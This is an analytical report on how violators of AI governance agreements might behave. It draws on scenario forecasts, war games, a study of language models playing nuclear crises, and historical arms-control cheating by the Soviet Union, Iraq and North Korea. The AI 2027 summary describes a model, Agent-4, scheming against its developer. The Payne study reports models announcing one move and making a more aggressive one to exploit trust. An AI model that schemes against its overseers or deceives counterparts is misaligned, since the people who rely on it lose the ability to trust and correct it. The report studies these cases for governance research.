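*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its five authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a prediction but warn that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, when most of the scenario's rule-breaking takes place.

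The main violation in the story is China's theft of OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. They consider stealing the current model, Agent-1, but wait and steal its successor, Agent-2, in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

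China is a calculating violator here. It has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its leaders time the theft to gain the most from it. Better security or a credible threat might therefore have stopped them, but the Americans improve their security too late and retaliate only after the theft. The Americans don't try an agreement either. By August China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

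OpenBrain also breaks a norm, although it technically keeps its promise. It had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute never sees the models OpenBrain uses internally. The story includes no penalty for this, and a purely calculating company would have done the same.

By September OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals the company didn't intend and is willing to scheme against it. Agent-4 is a model rather than a lab, company or state, but it makes OpenBrain a disordered organisation because the company's leaders no longer know what most of their research workforce is doing. A fine would affect the leaders but wouldn't change anything Agent-4 does.

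The story then splits into two endings. In one OpenBrain keeps racing, and in the other it slows down and shuts off Agent-4. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the results as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Which ending follows depends on how the Americans react to a rival two months behind, because the White House believes that slowing down would mean a catastrophic defeat. The Chinese theft comes before both endings, so it doesn't determine which one occurs.

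Different actors might react differently. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. But it also makes a major change to what happens once OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, so a reader can't tell how much of any difference in the outcome is due to the extra competitors.

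### A treaty written with cheating in mind

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes it will be ten years before anyone can assemble enough computing power that inspectors can't trace. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that companies would be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outside groups could check their work.

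The violator in this scenario is a state that signs an agreement and then cheats. The plan considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and explains why it would probably fail. It also puts each side's newest computers where the other side can reach them, so a state that defects stands to lose the advantage it sought. A calculating violator would therefore comply. The arrangement could also stop a state that ignored every incentive, provided the other side was willing to seize or destroy its computers.

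A violator that controlled all of the untracked 1.5% of computing power would have about one sixty-sixth as much as the tracked sites. That ratio understates the danger because the treaty holds the tracked sites back, so the violator would only have to get past the agreed limit before anyone noticed.

China could also try to train a frontier model on phones and ordinary computers instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that this would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. China might conceivably gather that many machines, but not in secret.

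Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can show that a state has broken the agreement but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman also disputes the plan's description of its verification as "trustless", since each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other side's initial declaration of its chips.

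Readers of the plan have argued about whether either state would want to cheat. One view is that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to run a secret project. The reply is that each state could still gain power from an AI slightly beyond the agreed limit, so more fear would lower the limit without reducing the temptation to exceed it. The dispute is partly about what kind of actor a government is, since the first view fits a state that would race only because it misjudged the danger, while the second fits a calculating one.

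A commenter on the announcement also points out that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. Both points concern politics within one country, which a model of a treaty between two unified states can't capture.

### The same act under four regimes

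Whether racing ahead breaks a norm depends on the rules in force. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four regimes and rate how much of each major risk they involve. One of these risks is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Regime | Where non-compliance enters | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
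|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | hidden chips, or known chips doing forbidden work | low | low | low | mid |
| US National Project | the project itself breaks international norms, and terrorists may obtain its models | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | few binding rules, but malicious actors can use openly released models | high | high | mid | mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | states hide their progress, and rivals attack their projects | mid | low | high | mid |

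Training a much more powerful model would violate a halt on AI development. The same training run would carry out government policy in a national project, and it might be allowed under light-touch rules. Under a threat of sabotage, similar to the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it could provoke an attack.

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, and are not based on games or statistics. The low ratings for a halt seem to assume that states comply with it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but a single column can't show how quickly the risk of losing control would rise if one state secretly continued development.

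The proposed sabotage regime requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. This is a weakness because a project that improved its security for good reasons could look like it was preparing to cheat.

### Games with officials and experts

In war games, people make such decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Girven reports 52 runs over about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND has since completed hundreds of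 runs, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of one scenario. The players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

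Nobody in this scenario has clearly broken a rule. The players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were true, and their advice depended on what they believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

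A crisis can lead players to break norms even when their aims are ordinary. Some may be misinformed and would follow normal procedure if they had better evidence about the first-mover advantage. Players in several runs wanted the government to be able to assess that advantage quickly.

The game can't show how China would respond, because nobody plays China, which appears only in the intelligence reports. The exercise ends with advice to the president, so players who recommend a threat never find out whether it works.

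Intelligence Rising, a separate exercise, began as a free-form game in 2018 and got firmer rules a year later. Players represent governments, including China's, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Because rivals play together, a player who breaks a promise can see how the others react and change course.

Its three lead facilitators have drawn lessons from games played between September 2020 and July 2024, and an independent party elicited their views in a structured way. Experienced facilitators are well placed to notice recurring patterns, but their recollections are a poor basis for estimating how often players cheat, because a dramatic betrayal is easier to remember than an agreement that held.

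### Nuclear crises between language models

Language models can play many more games than officials have time for. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each pair met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and the announcement didn't have to match the move.

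Broken promises are easy to measure because announcements are separate from moves. When the stakes were low, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, 70% of its moves were more aggressive than announced. Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, so it looks like a calculating violator that builds trust and then exploits it.

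In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that the gap between Claude's words and moves might also mean that Claude's side "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne attributes this mistake to projection, since GPT-5.2 valued consistency and treated Claude's inconsistency as incompetence.

The program also had a small probability of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised action. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. Players reached full nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, which an accident then raised to full nuclear war.

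Gemini used apparent irrationality as a strategy. It described unpredictability as a deliberate tool, and its moves matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its twelve games against the other models. This record is consistent with the earlier result that a reputation for never stopping can backfire, but twelve games are too few to establish it.

Threats rarely worked on any of the models. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly.

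These results do not show that human leaders would behave the same way. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and says that such simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning. Payne also cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The victory conditions in Payne's simulations were artificial, and newer models have since superseded all three that were tested.

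### Scripts and casts

In each of these exercises, the designers decided much about the violator in advance. The team that designed the treaty in *Plan A* also wrote the attempt to cheat on it, the project under the dam. That project fails, which shows that the team could think of plausible ways to catch it, but an opponent with months to prepare might find a way around those methods. A fairer test would give the treaty to a separate team and reward it for cheating successfully.

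Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which invited the unpredictable play that Gemini became known for. But the briefing can't be the whole explanation, because the models responded to it differently. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

The outcome could depend heavily on which models played. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. GPT-5.2's restraint also seemed to depend on deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines had different stories, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

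The RAND results also depended on who played, since players facing the same crisis gave different advice. This variation is a serious weakness in a forecast, but it is useful for studying violators because it shows that one run with one group of players can't establish whether an agreement is robust.

It is harder to tell whether human players hold back from extreme moves. A player in a two-hour exercise has nothing real to lose, which may encourage boldness, but an official whose colleagues are watching may avoid a move that would look reckless. The choices of language models can't settle this. Designers could test for it by letting some players submit their moves anonymously and comparing those moves with the other players' moves.

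### Rerunning one theft with five kinds of actor

The theft in *AI 2027* would make a good experiment. Designers could have one team play the Americans and another the Chinese, start every game from the same events up to early 2027, and change only the Chinese team's secret instructions.

| Kind of actor | Instructions to the Chinese team | What might prevent the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating violator | weigh the value of the weights against likely losses | a credible penalty announced beforehand, or better security |
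| Misinformed violator | you believe, wrongly, that the Americans would reject any treaty | an American offer that China can verify |
| Violator with unusual aims | coming second is as bad as a catastrophe | better security, or a guaranteed share of the benefits |
| Disordered organisation | your spies may go ahead without your approval | internal controls, or a warning that reaches the leaders in time |
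| Never-stopping type | keep trying to steal the weights whatever happens | security that makes the theft impossible |

An umpire could roll dice to decide whether the disordered organisation's spies obey, much as Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's move. The type that never stops doesn't need a human player, because its instructions leave nothing to decide.

Researchers should run each version with at least two American policies. In the first, the Americans retaliate after the theft, as they do in the original story. In the second, they announce the penalty beforehand and offer a treaty with inspections. Six runs of each combination, with different players each time, would make 60 games. At RAND's scale, that is about 1,600 player hours, slightly more than RAND's first 52 runs took. The experiment could show which American policy works against which kind of thief, but not how likely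 a real theft is.

The American team shouldn't know which instructions the other side has. After each game, its members could say which kind of actor they thought they had faced and why. Their mistakes would be worth recording because patience and a hotline may be the right response to a government that has lost control of its spies, but would give a calculating government more time to steal.

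## Were states that broke arms agreements beyond the reach of incentives?

Opened archives, defectors' accounts and records captured by invading armies give historians some idea of what Soviet and Iraqi officials told each other while they were breaking arms agreements. North Korea's records remain closed, so historians have to infer its aims from more than thirty years of negotiations.

All three states made some concessions on at least part of their weapons work in response to threats or rewards, so none behaved like a never-stopping type. But incentives also failed with each of them for years at a time, and the reasons differed.

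### The Soviet Union's secret programme

The United States announced an end to its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, followed in 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the two superpowers removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the original British draft. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

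The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed near. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union also stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

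Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors behind the Soviet decision, including the military's desire for any new technology the West had, the view that such weapons could be decisive in a war with the United States or China, and a good chance of hiding the work behind a civilian biotechnology industry. This looks like the reasoning of a calculating violator, since the weapons seemed valuable and the treaty provided no inspections. However, the evidence is indirect because the relevant documents remain classified and the scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to know why leaders made the decision.

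Some of the pressure came from scientists who had little interest in weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up, and he reportedly warned the leadership that it needed genetic engineering for weapons. Zilinskas quotes him, without being sure the remark is authentic, as saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Brezhnev took little interest in military questions and left them to the defence ministry. The relevant payoffs were therefore partly those of a research community and a branch of the military, which may have differed from those of the Soviet Union as a whole.

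### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating too?

Soviet officials had some reason to think the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, because American agencies had told them it was. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the two agencies used a double agent to report that the work was continuing in secret. They stopped in mid-1971, soon after the White House found out.

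Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg's own statements differ in emphasis. The history he wrote with Zilinskas, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that Soviet officials produced more anthrax because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. According to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book's view is that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

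These positions are compatible if the false reports influenced the amount of anthrax but not the decision to break the treaty. Leitenberg relies on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee documents that never mention the American deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Soviet institutions also sustained the belief that the Americans had an offensive programme. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings that made this claim. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known it was false. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals obtain funding. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and its leader complained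 that the visit was superficial.

The Soviet Union was to some extent a misinformed violator, but better information might not have changed its behaviour. Opening a laboratory to inspectors can correct a rival's false belief only if the people who report back want their leaders to know the truth.

### Leaders who couldn't close the programme

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention 17 years earlier.

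Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin documents to trace what happened next. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry withdrew the proposal a day later. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The following day the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to the outside world.

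Leitenberg says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying its existence to Western leaders. Senior American and British officials pressed him and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed and promised to abolish it. But the officers who had run it kept their jobs, and talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed by 1996. Western governments had more success with money. They paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, and in doing so gained enough access to confirm that the conversion was real. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*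 reports that the State Department still lists Russia among the countries failing to meet their biological weapons commitments.

The violation began as a calculated decision, but the organisation carrying it out had become disordered and no longer responded to incentives as a single actor. The civilian institutes needed the money, but the defence ministry protected the military laboratories, and Yeltsin did little to overrule it.

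### Iraq's trouble with coming clean

Iraq used chemical weapons in its war against Iran in the 1980s and worked secretly on biological and nuclear weapons. After a coalition led by the United States drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up all these weapons under inspection. Economic sanctions were to remain until it did.

Iraq's scientists recommended disclosing everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, overruled them and decided to declare only what outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment for a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq then secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons. This made its position worse, because nobody had counted the weapons first and Iraq could never fully prove that they were gone.

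According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq needed to satisfy the Security Council to get the sanctions lifted, but every new admission proved that its earlier statements had been false. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. When Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraqi officials expected him to reveal everything, so they handed over the documents they had hidden. Sceptical governments took the documents as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

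Becker's formula assumes that an actor that obeys the rule escapes the penalty, so it leaves out the chance that sanctions continue after a government complies. Suppose that hiding its past is worth 10 units to a government, and that sanctions do it 15 units of harm. If full disclosure were certain to end the sanctions, the government would gain 5 by disclosing. If disclosure had only a 20% chance of ending them, it would prevent 3 units of harm on average, so the government would go on hiding. Raising the harm from sanctions to 40 would increase that average to only 8, because the sanctions would probably continue even after disclosure. Keeping the harm at 15 but raising the chance of relief to 70% would increase the average to 10.5, which is enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

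*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraq that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, rates how believable Iraq found both the threats against it and the prospect of relief.

| Period | What Iraq did | Credibility of threats | Credibility of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | expanded its nuclear work after Israel bombed a reactor | high | low |
| 1991 | admitted inspectors and destroyed weapons | high | high |
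| 1991–93 | admitted what inspectors could prove, then accepted long-term monitoring | high | medium |
| 1994 | moved troops towards Kuwait | high | low |
| 1995 | handed over hidden documents after the defection | high | medium |
| 1996–98 | stopped cooperating | high | low |
| 2002 | readmitted inspectors | very high | low |
| 2003 | rejected an ultimatum for Saddam to leave | very high | very low |

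Iraq faced credible threats in all eight periods, including the four in which it conceded nothing, so a lack of credible threats can't explain its defiance. It made concessions in all three periods when relief seemed at least moderately likely, but in only one of the other five, 2002, which the study accepts as a failure of its theory. The pattern is persuasive, but eight periods are few, and a scholar who already knows how Iraq behaved can easily judge relief more likely in the years when it cooperated.

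Iraq had good reason to doubt that sanctions would be lifted. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected lifting them if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year the United States made overthrowing Saddam its official policy. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to do without the inspectors.

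### Orders that nobody followed

Even when Saddam wanted to cooperate, the Iraqi state often didn't. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, describes ministers spending hours pleading with their staff to help the inspectors. Some employees hid valuable documents in their gardens, either to profit from them or because they expected the regime to fall. Saddam's senior officials didn't always believe the weapons were gone, and Saddam kept asking whether the country really had no active programmes.

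Attempts to avoid trouble could also look like deception. When weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, Iraqi officials told their staff never to mention nerve gas. Iraq had none, but the inspectors suspected it of removing evidence.

Up to 1991, Iraq was a calculating violator. Afterwards it still weighed costs and benefits, but it was also disorganised and faced a penalty that compliance might not remove. Scholars differ over which of these problems mattered more. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much for the failure and the governments applying the pressure too little. Another theory is that Iraq let people think it still had weapons in order to frighten Iran. UN inspectors suggested this as early as 1992, but the study found no new evidence for it in the records. The study also rejects the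 view that Saddam was simply irrational, since the recordings show officials repeatedly discussing which concessions might end the sanctions.

If Iraqi disorder was the main obstacle, inspectors needed more patience and better ways to reach lower officials. If the main obstacle was that the prospect of sanctions relief wasn't credible, only the Security Council, and above all the United States, could have changed that.

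### What did North Korea respond to?

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making weapons, and steps towards normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years. According to the Center for American Progress, the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang in October 2002 to accuse North Korea of running a separate, secret programme to enrich uranium. Both countries had abandoned their commitments by the end of the year, according to Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

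The Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point* reports that when the agreement broke down, North Korea had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of plutonium and probably no highly enriched uranium. Its centrifuge programme had barely begun, and it was in the fourth year of a voluntary halt to missile launches. The incentives had clearly limited what it could build, even though they hadn't persuaded it to give up every route to a bomb.

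Analysts still disagree about whether this counts as success. Long argues in *Assessing Engagement* (2006) that the American incentives "worked" and could work again. Aoki describes the opposing view in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (2018), that the failure of two cooperative agreements shows that cooperation can't restrain North Korea. Hecker (2022), an American nuclear scientist who has visited North Korea's main nuclear complex, calls the charge that North Korea cheated on every agreement "neither true nor helpful". Hecker thinks it pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time.

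North Korea's behavior is consistent with that of a calculating violator that wanted to keep its options open. Later events also suggest that it responded to specific rewards and losses. In 2005, American action against a bank in Macau led to about $25 million in North Korean money being frozen. North Korea boycotted the nuclear talks for more than a year, then shut down its reactor in 2007 after getting the money back. In February 2012, it agreed to suspend long-range missile tests and some nuclear work in return for food aid. It tried to launch a satellite two months later, and the United States cancelled the aid.

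Sanctions and offers of talks have not led North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un called for a larger arsenal in November 2026, days after ignoring Donald Trump's offer to meet. This doesn't show that North Korea is indifferent to incentives. The Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* attributes the country's decision to build and keep the bomb mainly to deep fears about its security, reinforced by domestic and diplomatic motives. A government with those fears has little reason to trade a weapon that it believes keeps it in power for fuel and food.

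North Korea would also have to give up more now than in 2002, because its small, unfinished programme has become an arsenal. It has since seen Saddam overthrown after he had disarmed, and Muammar Gaddafi overthrown and killed in 2011 after giving up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. A promise of safety would have to be much more credible today to have the same effect.

Stanford University Press's *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*, which summarises a book on these negotiations, criticises the Bush administration for killing the agreement and so allowing North Korea to restart its plutonium complex. The criticism is convincing about the plutonium. It is harder to know whether the enrichment programme would have given North Korea a bomb anyway, since nobody outside the country knows how far its leaders in 2002 meant to take it.

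### Do "rogue" states start more conflicts?

Analysts worried about exceptional states long before "rogue" became a common term. In *Crazy States* (1971), the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror separated the qualities that people tend to combine when they call a government crazy, including how extreme its goals are, how committed it is to them, how much risk it will accept and how well it chooses its means. A state could have extreme goals and still pursue them intelligently. Dror considered such a state, which in this report's terms is a violator with unusual aims, especially dangerous because a state that chose its means badly would probably do less damage.

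In a 2005 article using data from 1980 to 2001, Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore found little evidence that the states American officials had labelled "rogues" were, as a group, more likely than others to start militarised international disputes. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In earlier work, they had defined rogues by how they treated their own people, and found that more repressive and discriminatory states were more likely to get into disputes. How a government treats its own people may therefore predict disputes better than whether American officials call it a rogue.

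The 2005 result is limited because the labelled states were also among those the United States watched and threatened most, and they might have started more conflicts without that pressure. But if the pressure did restrain them, they were responding to incentives, which the label was supposed to rule out.

Looking mad might still help a leader make threats. Richard Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would give way if it thought he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons. In a 2019 article, the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguished leaders who seem to have extreme preferences from those who seem not to weigh consequences, and leaders who seem mad about one issue from those who seem mad in general. Using Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam and Gaddafi as examples, McManus argued that the most useful reputation is for having extreme preferences about one issue. Opponents can then believe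 the leader's threat and still expect concessions on that issue to bring peace.

McManus's later statistical study found that a reputation for madness generally made it harder for leaders to deter challenges, although a slight reputation could sometimes help in a crisis. Joshua Schwartz reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023 after five survey experiments, in which apparent madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign opponents but reduced their support at home. Survey respondents don't have to live with the results of giving in or fighting, so the historical data probably deserve more weight. Those data are also consistent with the race model in which a reputation for never stopping only encourages a rational rival to keep racing.

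A longer dispute concerns whether deterrence theory describes leaders at all. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a leader will attack only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In 1989 Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended it against historians who had collected cases in which deterrence failed. They objected that these historians mostly studied crises, where deterrence had already partly broken down. If a threat stops 90 of 100 possible attacks, a historian who studies only the other ten will find that the threat never worked.

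Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied in the same journal issue that the theory does not explain why leaders take such risks. In the cases they studied, leaders in political trouble often felt they had to act and persuaded themselves that the danger was small. A stronger threat may not deter such a leader, and may even add to the leader's feeling of having no choice.

The selection problem also affects these cases. All three states are famous because they broke agreements, so their histories can show why incentives failed but not how often incentives fail.

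### Extreme aims and organised means

Aum Shinrikyo is a useful contrast because its aims really were extreme. This Japanese religious group, led by Shoko Asahara, expected an apocalyptic war and came to see mass killing as part of its mission. It recruited trained scientists, set up companies and bought laboratory equipment. Its members tried and failed to kill people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, then released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two sarin attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

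Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 study of the group's weapons programmes. The members had worked for years, changed methods when one failed and built a plant meant to produce sarin by the ton. This required an ability to plan, and Aum fits Dror's description of extreme goals pursued by rational means, although its scientists also made serious technical mistakes.

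The group responded to the risk of detection. After a newspaper reported in January 1995 that police had found traces of sarin near its compound, it disposed of its stock and disguised the plant. But when it learned that a police raid was coming, it quickly made a new, impure batch and attacked the subway, apparently hoping to disrupt the investigation. The threat of punishment changed its methods and timing but not its goals. A warning can lead such an actor to attack sooner, so the authorities need to remove its weapons before it knows they are coming.

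The approach suited to Aum Shinrikyo is almost the opposite of what might have worked in Iraq, where officials needed to know in advance what they would gain by cooperating. Iraq's leaders became less willing to disclose anything when they were treated like Aum, but offering Aum rewards for cooperating would have given it more time.

### Do states break agreements because they can't keep them?

Iraq's disobedient officials are an extreme example of unintended noncompliance, which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes considered common. In *On Compliance*, a 1993 article, they argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that failures usually result from ambiguous wording, inability to carry out promises, or the time needed to make changes. They therefore recommended clearer rules, more openness, technical help and ways of settling disputes, and thought formal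 sanctions were seldom useful.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high rates of compliance might only mean that most agreements require little of states. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so preventing cheating takes more punishment.

In the prisoners' dilemma described earlier, a lab that races while the other slows down gains an extra 1, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough to stop it. If an agreement covers twice as much and every payoff doubles, racing alone brings an extra 2, and the same penalty is too small.

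The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates this objection. The United States had already decided to destroy its weapons, so the treaty required little more of it, and its compliance is weak evidence that treaties work. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a large and growing programme to comply. The Soviet leadership also knew exactly what the treaty prohibited, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains the original violation.

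Chayes and Chayes better explain what came later. The Russian government did not deliver all that Yeltsin promised, and Western help with conversion achieved more than repeated protests. The 2012 deal with North Korea broke down partly because its wording was ambiguous, which let Pyongyang claim that a satellite launch was not a missile test. Clearer wording would have removed that excuse, though a government that wanted to test its rockets might have found another.

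The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A state may sign in good faith but lack the means to comply, or it may be able to comply but prefer to cheat, and the same government can do both at different times. The argument by Downs and colleagues is more relevant to an AI agreement that would require a leading developer to give up a real advantage, because the temptation to cheat would be large. Their argument is also a reason for caution about the promises labs have kept so far, since keeping commitments that require little sacrifice doesn't show that the labs would keep one that requires a lot.

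### What happens after someone gets caught?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, then a researcher at RAND, published *After Detection—What?*. American negotiators were concentrating on how to detect violations of arms control agreements, but Iklé argued that detection would deter only a violator that feared what the other side would do next. The injured government might find the evidence ambiguous, hesitate to pay for new weapons, or prefer not to admit that its agreement had failed. A violator could expect this and take advantage of it.

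In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation, but a caught violator has only a 10% chance of being punished, the overall probability is 9%. For the lab in the first section, which could gain 10 from a shortcut and faced a fine of 50, the expected penalty would be 4.5, and it would rise only to 5 if inspectors caught every violation.

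Soviet leaders had little to fear after the 1989 defection. The American and British governments had detailed evidence, but they kept it private and only protested. President Bush did not mention it to Gorbachev at their summit that December, when they had the future of Germany to discuss. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the West wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on matters that may have been more urgent, but that priority benefited the people running the weapons programme.

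Iraq already faced a heavy penalty, which depended too little on what it did next. The American response to North Korea's enrichment programme ended the agreement that was holding back plutonium production. The United States could have kept the plutonium freeze while negotiating over uranium, although ignoring the violation altogether might have encouraged others.

A response therefore has to hurt the violator, stop when the violation stops, and preserve whatever part of the agreement is still working. These requirements can conflict, because a penalty that governments can lift quickly may also be easy for them not to impose.

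### How far does this apply to AI?

Some parts of the Soviet case apply to AI. Genetic engineering could serve medicine or weapons, so Biopreparat could hide its weapons work behind civilian research. Much AI research is also dual-use, and a forbidden training run could look like ordinary commercial work. Ovchinnikov's success is also a warning for AI. Researchers who want more computing power have a reason to tell their government that a rival is about to pull ahead, and officials who depend on them for advice may struggle to check the claim.

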